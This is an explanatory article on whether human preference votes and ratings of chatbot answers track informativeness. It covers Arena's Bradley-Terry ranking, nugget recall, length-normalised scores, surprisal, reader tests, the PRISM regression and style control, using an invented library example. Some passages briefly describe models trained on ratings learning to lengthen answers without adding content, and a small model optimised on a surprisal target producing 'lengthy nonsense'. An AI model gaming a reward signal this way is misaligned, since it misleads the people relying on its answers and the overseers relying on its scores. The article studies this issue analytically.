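# Do human preference ratings measure how informative AI answers are?

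## What a preference rating records and what "informative" means

A preference rating records a person's judgement of an answer's overall quality, either as a score or as a choice between two answers. Companies that build AI chatbots and researchers who study them collect many such ratings, because most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key that a computer could use to mark the reply. Informativeness is narrower than overall quality. It is how much true information relevant to the question an answer gives a particular reader. The two may be related, since someone who asks a question presumably wants to learn something and will favour the reply that teaches the most. Whether people do so is an empirical question, and the result depends partly on what the raters are asked to do.

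### How people rate answers

The simplest method is to score each answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to rate the output of several language models (the programs behind chatbots) from 1 to 5, "according to whatever criteria they feel are important". Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used a scale from 1 to 7 and told annotators to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement. Neither scale measures how much the reader learned, and a 5 given for clear layout is recorded the same way as a 5 given for a complete set of facts.

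The other common method is a pairwise choice. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Its builders preferred choices to scores because they saw no way to get a crowd of strangers to grade by one standard, and choosing between two answers doesn't require one. They had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the total above 10 million in June 2026.

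Arena gives its voters very little instruction. Its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* tells them to vote for the response they prefer, and its *How It Works* tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". A visitor in a hurry and a visitor who wants every detail can therefore both follow the instructions and vote for opposite answers.

Bansal and colleagues had annotators judge the same answers in two ways, by scoring each answer singly and by choosing between pairs. When the researchers turned each pair of scores into the choice it implied, the two methods disagreed in about 60% of comparisons. Most of these disagreements were between a tie and a winner. They made up about 45% of the 500 comparisons that people judged, while outright reversals made up only about 14%. Choices are also noisy. When the researchers checked a fourth annotator against the majority of three others,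 the agreement was about 63%, with half credit where only one side called a tie. The form of the question also seems to affect how annotators judge content. In one case, annotators who chose between two answers favoured the denser one, while annotators who scored the answers singly marked it down for its density. The paper's abstract gives an example of the opposite, so it would be unwise to conclude that either method favours dense writing.

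### From votes to a ranking

A heap of pairwise votes is not yet a ranking, since nobody compares every model with every other. Arena's *FAQ* names the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, as its way of getting from one to the other. The method gives each competitor a single score, s, and assumes that the chance of competitor 1 beating competitor 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

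P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance rises towards 1 as the gap widens. A computer then searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 75 of 100 votes, and Y beats model Z in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 to 1 for X over Y and 1.5 to 1 for Y over Z, and the score gaps are the natural logarithms of those odds, 1.10 and 0.41. If Z's score is set at 0, Y's is 0.41 and X's is about 1.50. The formula then gives X a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.50)), or about 82%, of beating Z, although no voter has compared the two.

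According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, at half the weight of a decisive vote, and rescales the scores to make them easier to read. In a sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* (LMArena is an earlier name of the company), the model in first place has 1,124 points and the model in tenth place has 1,061. If 400 points stand for odds of ten to one, as in chess's Elo system, voters would choose the first model over the tenth about 59% of the time.

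*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two assumptions behind the ranking: the sampling of comparisons must be unbiased, and a chain of matches must connect every model to every other. The ranking also assumes that one score per model is enough. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. This is probably because closely related models differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

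The ranking is therefore a fairly sound summary of the votes, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did. If every visitor picked the longer answer, the same formula would rank the chatbots by answer length, with narrow margins of error.

The reasons behind people's votes matter because AI companies use such ratings to promote, test and train their models. Leading companies routinely cite their Arena positions when they launch a model, as The Next Web reports, and they also test unreleased models on the site under code names before deciding what to publish. In training, developers use ratings to build a reward model, which predicts the answer that people would prefer. They then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Bakshi and colleagues note that most reward models rest on the same Bradley-Terry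 formula. Through this training, tastes that influence votes on a website can also shape the answers of a chatbot with millions of users.

### Four answers about a library

In an invented example, a newcomer to a town asks a chatbot, "I want to join the library this Saturday. What do I need to know?" The newcomer needs four facts: the library opens at ten, the registration desk closes at noon, membership is free, and new members must bring photo identification. The four possible answers below are all true.

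| Answer | Text | Words | Needed facts | Extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On Saturday the library opens at ten. Membership is free, and you will need to bring photo identification with you. | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| B | Thank you for your question about joining the library this Saturday! On Saturday the library opens at ten, so that is when you can go in. Membership is free, which means there is nothing to pay. You will also need to bring photo identification with you, so please remember to take it along. I hope this helps. Enjoy your visit! | 60 | 3 | 0 |
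| C | On Saturday the library opens at ten, but the registration desk closes at noon. Membership is free, and you will need to bring photo identification with you. The building dates from 1931. The collection holds 40,000 books. A local history group meets there on the first Tuesday of each month. The main reading room has enough chairs for thirty people. | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| D | On Saturday the library probably opens at ten. Membership should be free, as far as I know, and it seems likely that you will need to bring along photo identification. | 30 | 3 | 0 |

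Semantic richness is the number of distinct ideas or facts in a text, whether or not the reader needs them. C is the richest of the four answers, with eight. B is three times as long as A but no richer, because its thanks, repetitions and good wishes are padding, meaning words that lengthen an answer without adding content.

Information density is content per word. A is much denser than B. C is as long as B but nearly as dense as A, so length alone is a poor guide to density.

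Richness and density can be counted from the text alone, but informativeness also depends on the reader. C is the most informative answer for the newcomer, solely because of one clause about the registration desk. Someone who relies on A and arrives at one o'clock will find the library open and the desk closed. The date of the building doesn't help the newcomer, though it might be the only useful line for a student of local architecture. A reader who already knows that membership is free gains less from any of the four answers.

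Overall quality is the broadest of these ideas, and it is what raters are asked to judge when they give a preference. It can include informativeness, but also tone, layout, politeness and how easy the answer is to read. A sensible person might prefer A to C because A is shorter, or B to A because B is warmer.

### Why more content is not always more informative

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how much a speaker ought to say in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, and he set out the maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* gives the maxim of quantity in two parts. A speaker should be as informative as is required, and no more informative than is required. The purpose of the exchange determines how much is required, and here the purpose is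 to join a library on Saturday.

By that standard, A gives too little information because it omits the noon deadline, and C gives too much. The first two sentences of C (27 words) would have met the maxim exactly. B is harder to classify because its padding contains no information, so it is not strictly over-informative. Its fault may instead fall under Grice's maxim of manner, that speakers should be clear. Hosking and colleagues read the maxim of quantity more broadly, as ruling out repetition too.

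The ban on saying too much is the weaker half. In a passage that the blog post *logic and conversation* (2020) reproduces, Grice called it "disputable" because a speaker who says too much may still be cooperating. Extra facts can do harm, though one could defend C's because they are true, come last, and take the newcomer a few seconds to read. A reader may suppose that the Tuesday meeting has some bearing on how to join, because people usually mention things for a reason. And if the deadline had come after the mention of the 40,000 books, a hurried reader might have missed it, so adding facts can leave a reader with fewer of the ones that matter.

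Maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say something with little evidence behind it. One solution, shown in D, is to make the claim but hedge it with words such as "probably", which weaken the speaker's commitment. The hedge is useful information if the opening hours are really in doubt, but if they are posted on the library door, it gives the newcomer needless worry and ten more words to read.

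### Whether the rating measures what its users take it to measure

In test design, construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. A town might count library loans to find out how much its residents read. The count would have poor construct validity if many people borrowed books without reading them, or bought most of what they read. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not simply reproduce a measure of something else. The loan count would lack it if loans per household could be predicted almost perfectly from walking distance to the library.

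A preference rating may be a valid measure of preference without being a valid measure of informativeness. If ratings measure informativeness, they should rise when an answer gains a needed fact at the same length, and stay the same when it gains only words. A proposed measure of informativeness is also of little use if it merely reproduces word counts or the ratings themselves.

Hosking and colleagues offer some early evidence on how much factual accuracy affects ratings. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores, another marked the same outputs for ten types of error, and a regression estimated how much each type lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The models date from 2023 and made cruder mistakes than current ones, so the exact sizes of these effects may have changed. The list of errors includes repetition and irrelevance,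 which are ways of saying too much, but apart from outright refusal it has no category for leaving out something the reader needs, so A would have been marked as having no errors.

The same study suggests that asking raters about each quality separately only partly solves the problem. To check attention, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions were to judge facts in absolute terms. Their bad overall impression of the answer apparently affected their judgement of its facts. Arena now measures factuality as well as preference, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

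### Rival explanations of a high rating

When people rate one answer above another, they may be rewarding it for telling them more of what they needed. They may instead be rewarding cues that usually accompany information, such as length, headings or a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues expect some reliance on such cues, because annotators look for shortcuts and facts take effort to check. Length is a reasonable guide if longer answers generally contain more information, at least until a developer trains a chatbot on the ratings and it learns to write longer answers without adding information.

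It is also possible that raters are rewarding other things they legitimately want, such as ease of reading or courtesy. In that case, the raters have made no error if their ratings don't track informativeness, but it would be a mistake to use those ratings to measure it.

These explanations can all be partly true at once, and they are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. The library answers show why. The table shows which choice to expect under each explanation if the cue is length and the legitimate want is quick reading.

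| Choice | If raters reward needed facts | If raters reward length | If raters want a quick read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | No preference | B | A |
| B or C | C | No preference | No clear preference |
| A or C | C | C | A |

A vote for C over A could be explained by either information or length, because C has more needed facts and more words. Length is a confounder here, meaning that it varies with the feature under study and may explain the result. Most real pairs of answers probably resemble A and C more than A and B, since writers seldom triple the length of a text without adding information.

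Even raters who cared only about information could misjudge how informative an answer is. The newcomer asked the question because they did not know the answer. If they see only A and B, they can't tell that both omit the noon deadline until they get to the library on Saturday, days after rating the answers, so they may rate either one as complete.

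## Ways to measure how informative an answer is

The newcomer had nothing to compare answers A and B with, so they could not tell that both left out the noon deadline. A measure of informativeness can provide a comparison through a list of facts that a good answer should contain, or a test that people take before and after reading. Measures that take less work skip the comparison and only count features of the text. Every measure depends on a judgement about what a reader should get from an answer, which is why different measures rank the four library answers differently.

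### Nugget scoring

A nugget is a small, separately checkable fact that a good answer should contain. Assessors at the US standards agency NIST began checking answers for nuggets in 2003, at TREC, the agency's yearly evaluation of search technology. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for systems that look up documents before they answer, and used the language model GPT-4o in place of the assessors.

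The program starts with passages relevant to the question. GPT-4o goes through them in batches, updating a single list of up to 30 facts, called nuggets, each at most 12 words long. It then labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worth having but not essential, and the program keeps the top 20. GPT-4o then compares the list with an answer and marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The answer has to match a nugget's meaning, but not its wording.

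The main score is a form of recall, which is the share of the wanted items that an answer contains:

vital strict score = fully supported vital nuggets / all vital nuggets

"Strict" means partial support earns no credit. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) also includes looser versions, with half credit for partial support or half weight for "okay" nuggets.

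If all four facts the newcomer needs are vital, A, B and D score 0.75 and C scores 1.0. But an assessor might label free membership as okay instead of vital, since the newcomer would find that out at the desk anyway. A's vital strict score then falls to two out of three, or 0.67. Another assessor might decide that D's "probably" and "should be" only partly support its facts, in which case D would score zero under the strict rule.

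These labels involve a value judgement, and people and models apply them differently. One question in the 2024 report is how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. GPT-4o labelled the nugget that rulers waged wars to capture more slaves "vital", and the NIST assessors who edited the list changed the label to "okay". They also judged matches differently. A sample answer mentions transporting captives to the coast. GPT-4o accepted this as support for the nugget that rulers took captives to "coastal slave forts", but the assessor rejected it. The answer matched four of the nine vital nuggets on the automatic list, while the report shows a match for only one of the six on the edited list.

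Such differences largely average out over many questions. Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.887 for rankings of whole systems but averaged only 0.490 for rankings of answers to a single question. The single-question average rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching, but the editing took about an hour per question. This matters for comparisons with preference ratings because raters judge individual answers, where automatic nugget scores agree least with human ones.

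The source of the list also affects what it can measure. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, scored about 5,000 comparisons from Search Arena, a version of Arena for chatbots that search the web. No official list of facts existed for these questions, so they drew nuggets from the two answers and the web pages behind them. In one test they used the answers alone. With A and B, that method would produce a list of three facts without the noon deadline, and both answers would get full marks. Such a list can show that one answer contains more than the other, but not what both leave out.

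### Whether the facts are true

A nugget score rises with each listed fact an answer includes, with no penalty for false statements. The 2024 report states that it does not account for invented facts. An answer with all four needed facts and a wrong address for the library would still score 1.0.

TREC's organisers deal with this by adding a second score. As Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, assessors compare each sentence with the document it cites and award 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a related TREC task, combines sentence support and nugget coverage in one number, their harmonic mean:

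F1 = 2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage)

An answer that covers every nugget but has support for only half its sentences scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

A supported sentence can still be false if the cited document is wrong, and it can also be uninformative. Upadhyay and colleagues show a sentence rated as fully supported in an answer about sport and society. It says that the impact of sport has many sides and lists four, all named in the question. Measures of factual precision have a similar limitation. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) notes that one such measure, FActScore, breaks a text into small facts and checks how many are correct. All four library answers would get full marks because precision doesn't account for omissions.

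A sentence can also be true and useful without matching anything on the list. In the RAGTIME evaluation, assessors found a nugget in only about 39% of the 24,399 sentences they checked. The rest may include both padding and useful facts missing from the list.

### Recall tends to rise with length

Adding a true sentence to an answer can raise its recall but can't lower it, and longer answers tend to score higher. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, compared answers to the same question. The average rank correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 when coverage was measured with criteria written by people, and 0.72 when it was measured with automatically generated nuggets. The researchers caution that length varied with system design, so these correlations don't show that length itself raised the scores.

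*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. Its researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed replies to 406 clinical scenarios. One model's median reply grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. The instruction changed both the content and the length of the replies, so the researchers attribute the higher scores to the two together.

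*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence that extra words alone don't raise an answer's score. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with typical correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But two families of answers, one about 2.3 times as long as the other, had almost identical average scores, at 0.875 and 0.868. The correlation within questions arises because a more complete answer usually needs more words, but a wordy style doesn't make an answer more complete. Similarly, library answer B is three times as long as A and has the same recall.

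So adding facts indiscriminately can inflate recall, though padding doesn't. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) describes "knowledge-dumping", in which a model writes far too much to hit as many expected keywords as possible. Readers may not want such answers. In *ResearchQA* (2025), coverage of scholarly questions kept rising until answers reached about 2,000 words, while experts' own answers on similar topics averaged 289 words.

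### Atomic content units and a penalty for length

Researchers who study summaries use much the same method but call the facts atomic content units. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), Liu, Fabbri and colleagues first took a reference summary and wrote out each of its facts as a separate unit. Crowdworkers then checked which units appeared in a computer's summary of the same article. A yes-or-no decision about one fact is fairly easy, and the workers agreed with one another more than in earlier studies of this kind. The basic score is again recall:

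f = matched units / all units

To offset the advantage of long summaries, Liu and colleagues also defined a length-normalised score:

normalised score = f × exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|) / α))

Here |s| is the number of words in the text, |r| is the number in the reference, and α sets how mild the penalty is. If the text is no longer than the reference, the exponent is zero and the score is f. If it is longer, the score shrinks exponentially with the number of extra words.

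A 20-word reference for the library question, containing four facts, could read: "On Saturday the library opens at ten and registration closes at noon. Membership is free. Bring photo identification with you." With α = 2, A has no length penalty and scores 0.75. B is three times as long as the reference, so its exponent is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, and its score is 0.75 × 0.37, or 0.28. C is as long as B, so it gets the same penalty and scores 0.37. D, at 30 words, scores 0.58.

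The adjustment penalizes any words beyond the length of the reference, redundant or not, though Liu and colleagues describe it as a redundancy penalty. It lowers C's score for its facts about the building exactly as much as it lowers B's for its thanks and good wishes. The excess-length score in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) has the same problem, because it counts the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer.

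α also determines how many words a missing fact is worth. With α = 2, A scores well above C even though A omits the deadline. C overtakes A only when α is above about 7. Liu and colleagues used 2, 5 and 0.5 for their three collections of summaries, choosing the values that removed the correlation between score and length. This is sensible for comparing programs that write at different lengths, but the resulting score can't show whether longer texts are more informative, because the method has removed any such pattern.

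Adjusting for length can reverse a result. On news articles, the summarising program MatchSum had a recall of 42.5%, against 36.4% for another program, GLOBAL, but MatchSum's summaries averaged 75 words and GLOBAL's averaged 56. After normalisation, GLOBAL scored slightly higher, with 34.1 to MatchSum's 33.7.

Both scores depend on how a text is divided into facts. "Bring photo identification" could be one fact or two, and Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. Both scores also give every fact the same weight. The older Pyramid method, which Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, starts from several reference summaries and weights each fact by the number of references that contain it. The weights therefore reflect what several writers chose to include rather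 than one person's idea of importance. If most writers forgot to mention the noon deadline, the method would give it too little weight.

Dividing text carefully into facts matters most when judging single short texts. Nawrath and colleagues instead treated each sentence of the reference as one unit, which ranked whole systems nearly as well as using facts that people had written out. But when they ranked individual summaries in a collection of very short ones, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.70 to 0.37.

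### Entity density

Counting facts takes a lot of work, so researchers often measure how dense a text is by counting named entities instead. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of people learning from a chatbot, defines entity density as the number of different people, organisations and places in a reply, divided by its total words. A program can calculate this instantly. The measure suits news and history better than everyday advice. For example, none of the four library answers names a person, organisation or place, so all four have a density of zero.

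Entity density is most useful when length stays fixed, because any rise in density then has to come from the content. *From Sparse to Dense* (2023) had GPT-4 write a summary with few entities and then rewrite it repeatedly, adding relevant new entities each time without making it longer. It kept length constant because length is a known confounder in judgements of summaries.

When answers vary in length, keyword density can mostly reflect how long they are. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, put 68 questions to five models in English and Norwegian and counted keywords per 100 words. A formula picked out at most 30 keywords per reply, and nearly all replies came close to that limit. Density therefore fell almost exactly as word count rose, with a rank correlation of about −1.0. English replies to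 English prompts averaged 428 words, and Norwegian replies to English prompts averaged 204. With 30 keywords each, replies of those lengths have about 7 and 15 keywords per 100 words, so the shorter replies look twice as dense whatever they contain. Nguyen and colleagues recognised this and advise against treating their density figure as an independent sign of quality.

Counting facts accurately avoids the cap, but a very short answer can still score too high. "Membership is free" has one fact in three words, or 3.3 per ten words. That is more than twice the density of any of the four library answers, but it would give the newcomer almost nothing they needed.

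### The scores of the four answers

The table uses the 20-word reference and α = 2. D's hedged facts count as present, and the last column includes C's four extra facts.

| Answer | Recall | Length-normalised score | Facts per ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, no deadline | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| B: padded, no deadline | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| C: complete, with extra facts | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
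| D: hedged, no deadline | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.0 |

C comes first on recall, third on the normalised score and second on density. Recall doesn't account for the time an answer takes to read. The normalised score penalises every word beyond the number the reference writer happened to use. Density gives every fact equal weight and has no penalty for omissions. If only needed facts count towards density, C drops to 0.7 per ten words and falls behind D.

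A ranks first on two of the three measures, although it is one of the answers that could send the newcomer to a closed desk. On their own, the first two sentences of C, which contain only the four needed facts, would score 1.0 on recall and 0.84 after normalisation, better than A on both. Their density is 1.48 facts per ten words, slightly below A's 1.5.

### How predictable the words are

Information theory offers a way to score a text without listing its facts. The surprisal of a word measures how unexpected it is after the words that precede it:

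surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is, using probabilities from a language model. A word with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10 bits. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) follows the usual practice in linguistics of calling a text's average surprisal its information density. This is different from the number of facts per word.

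The idea has some intuitive appeal. After "I hope this", the word "helps" is almost certain, so it tells the reader very little. After "the registration desk closes at", many times are possible, so "noon" tells the reader more. Stock phrases would probably lower B's average surprisal, while dates and figures would probably raise C's. Summing surprisal instead of averaging it would favour long answers, because no word has negative surprisal.

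A related method measures how much a compression program shrinks a text, since repetitive text shrinks the most. Length affects this measure too. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that AI-written texts became more compressible as they grew longer, while human texts did not, so it had to restrict its main comparison to documents of similar length. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) avoided the problem by using passages of equal length. Its trained compressor used more code for passages with high surprisal and for those with many rare names. This suggests that surprisal is somewhat related to factual content, though any good compressor should need more code for unpredictable text.

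The main weakness of using word probabilities is that an unexpected word may be false or irrelevant. "The desk closes at 3.17" is more surprising than "the desk closes at noon", and a string of random words is more surprising still. The probabilities also reflect a model's predictions, not the reader's. A model may assign "free" a high probability after "library membership is", but free membership could be news to someone from a country where libraries charge.

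Some researchers measure how evenly surprisal is spread through a text, because they think people prefer a steady flow of information. But a text can score well on this measure without being informative. When Li and Xu trained one small model only to reduce the variation in surprisal, its average reply grew from 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 7,221. They concluded that "lengthy nonsense" is an effective way to make surprisal more even.

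High surprisal may also make text harder to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared pairs of human and AI texts and found that predicted reading time per word tended to rise with surprisal (a correlation of 0.438). *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) explores whether pressure to pack in information leads models to use difficult constructions, such as long strings of nouns. For example, "Saturday library registration desk closing time: noon" is short and complete, but many people would have to read it twice.

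### What the reader can answer afterwards

The measures above give an answer the same score for everyone. A reader-based measure starts from what a particular person knows. The simplest version asks the same questions before and after reading:

gain = questions answered correctly after reading − questions answered correctly before

If a test has one question for each needed fact, a newcomer who knows nothing can gain three points from reading A and four from reading C. A newcomer who already knows that membership is free can gain two from A and three from C. The librarian gains nothing from either. If the newcomer who knows nothing overlooks the deadline in C, the gain drops to three, but C's recall is still 1.0 because the deadline is in the text.

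Nuggets can serve as questions for testing readers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) writes each nugget as a question with acceptable answers rather than as a statement, for example "When does the registration desk close on Saturday?" with the answer "noon". A researcher could use the same list to score the text and then to test the person who read it. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the text's content the reader missed.

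Information theory offers a finer measure, which is how much an answer reduces a reader's uncertainty. Suppose the newcomer thinks that nine, ten, eleven and twelve are equally likely opening times, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. If they believe A completely, it removes both bits. If D's "probably" leaves them 70% sure of ten, with the other 30% split evenly between the remaining times, about 1.36 bits are left, so D has removed only 0.64. Whether this makes D worse depends on the facts. If the library sometimes opens late, A has made the newcomer too confident, so a fair test has to compare beliefs with the truth as well as measure how firm they are.

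This measure comes closest to the definition of informativeness. It is also the most expensive, because each answer needs readers who have not seen the others. It still involves a value judgement, because whoever writes the questions decides what is worth knowing. If the questions were about the history of the building, C would come first and the other three would all score zero. Results also depend on whether people may look back at the text and how long they wait before the test.

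Asking people questions before they read an answer can also change how they use it. If researchers ask the newcomer when the registration desk closes, the newcomer learns that there is a closing time. They might then notice that A doesn't mention it and telephone the library, which an ordinary reader of A would have no reason to do. Researchers can avoid this by testing one group that has read the answer and another that has read nothing, but this measures only the average gain, not each person's.

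## What large collections of ratings show

Large public collections of ratings contain questions, answers, and the scores or votes people gave, but rarely include tests of what readers learned. Researchers using these collections measure features of each answer, such as its length or how many facts it contains, and estimate how strongly each feature is associated with a high rating. They usually use regression, which estimates how much the rating changes with one feature while the other measured features stay the same.

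### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied this method to PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. It contains ratings from crowdworkers living in 35 countries, who wrote their own prompts and scored replies from 21 language models. The reanalysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

Each conversation began with a single prompt that went to as many as four models, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared each answer only with the others in its conversation. Some people score everything generously, and some prompts are easier to answer well than others, but neither of these affects a comparison between answers that one person rated for one prompt. In outline, the regression is:

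rating = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The model effect accounts for some language models being better in general, and the position effect accounts for where an answer appeared on the screen. A program calculated twelve features from the text. Each weight is the difference in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, where the standard deviation is how much answers to the same prompt typically differ on that feature.

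| Feature | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |

Length has the largest weight, but it falls far short of determining the score. The highest and lowest scores in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. The model and position effects explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The remaining three-quarters includes variation from mood, taste and any content the features did not measure.

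### What raters think they are rewarding

Before the conversations, participants rated how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them, from 0 to 100. Being "factual and informative" averaged 88.7, just behind being helpful and relevant, at 89.6. The survey had no question about length. Chen and colleagues use the lens model of judgement, a psychological theory from the 1950s, to explain how people who say they want information might end up rewarding length.

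The lens model applies when people can't directly observe the quality they care about and must infer it from cues they can. Someone choosing a restaurant in a strange town can't taste the food first, so they look at how full the tables are. The model links the cues both to the real quality (whether full restaurants serve better food) and to the judgement (how much the visitor relies on full tables). A judge does well if the cues they rely on are good guides to the quality. The newcomer who reads library answer A can see that it is short but can't tell that the noon deadline is missing.

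In PRISM, participants later rated their favourite answer in each conversation on the same seven qualities. They tended to rate longer answers as more factual and informative, with one standard deviation of extra length going with 0.09 standard deviations of extra perceived quality. This association is small, partly because people were rating answers they already liked. Information density had an even weaker association with perceived quality than length did, at 0.01.

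PRISM has no evidence on how cues such as length relate to the real quality of answers, because nobody independently checked how many true, relevant facts the answers contained. It therefore can't show that participants mistook length for information. If the longer answers contained more such facts, participants were right to find them more informative.

The density measure is also crude. It counts numbers and capitalised words (except the first word of a sentence) per 100 words. By this count, library answer C is the densest of the four, at 6.7, because it contains "1931", "40,000", "Tuesday" and "Saturday". Three of these terms come from facts the newcomer doesn't need, while the noon deadline adds nothing to the count.

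The regression also measures the density of information instead of the amount. If two answers are equally dense and one is twice as long, the longer one contains twice as many names and numbers. Any effect of that difference is counted in the weight on length, so the 5.56 points include whatever value readers placed on being told more.

Several other results suggest that participants preferred longer answers partly because they contained more content. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments and found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while only 7% had asked for a shorter one. (Their search missed most such requests, so the true shares are probably higher.) People who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when they rated other conversations. Length had more weight when the prompt was long or the topic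 was controversial, and in those cases there is usually more to say. A preference for length alone would not obviously explain this difference.

The weight was much smaller, at 1.84 points, in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model. Two answers from one model probably differ less in what they cover, so extra length may add less content. The larger figure may also partly reflect differences between models that the model effect doesn't capture, such as a model writing more about subjects it knows well.

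PRISM limited the length of its answers, so they were short, with a median of 57 words. Adding a sentence to an answer that short may well give the reader information they lacked, but it may not when a current chatbot's answer already runs to several hundred words.

### Style control on public votes

Arena's ranking raises the same question about votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called style control. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone added, the formula becomes:

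P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁ − γz))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the models' scores, as before, and z is the normalised difference in length between the two answers, (length 1 − length 2) / (length 1 + length 2). The difference is divided by the combined length because 20 extra tokens matter more in an answer of 20 tokens than in one of 500. The weight γ is the same for every model and is estimated from the votes together with the scores. If γ is positive, longer answers tend to win, and each model's score excludes the advantage it gets from writing at length.

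LMSYS also included the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of decisive votes. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, roughly two-thirds of the gap between first and tenth place in the earlier sample ranking.

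The correction changed some models' positions considerably, though the first-place model stayed first. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The weights also depended on which features were in the regression. Without length, the weight on lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Answers with many lists also tend to be long, so when length was left out, the weight on lists included some of the preference for longer answers. The weight on length might fall in the same way if the regression included a good measure of how much information each answer contains, but neither LMSYS nor Arena has reported adding one.

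Arena still uses the method. Its FAQ says that it chose the Bradley-Terry formula partly because features for style control are easy to add. However, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking of models that search the web has used the ordinary formula by default since August 2025, because style affects those votes differently. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections, both unrelated to how informative an answer is, for votes that arise when it turns an ordinary chat into a comparison. One adjusts for an advantage to the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies.

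In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues also added emoji and emotional tone to the list of style features. A rival voting platform adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

### Citations that don't support the claim

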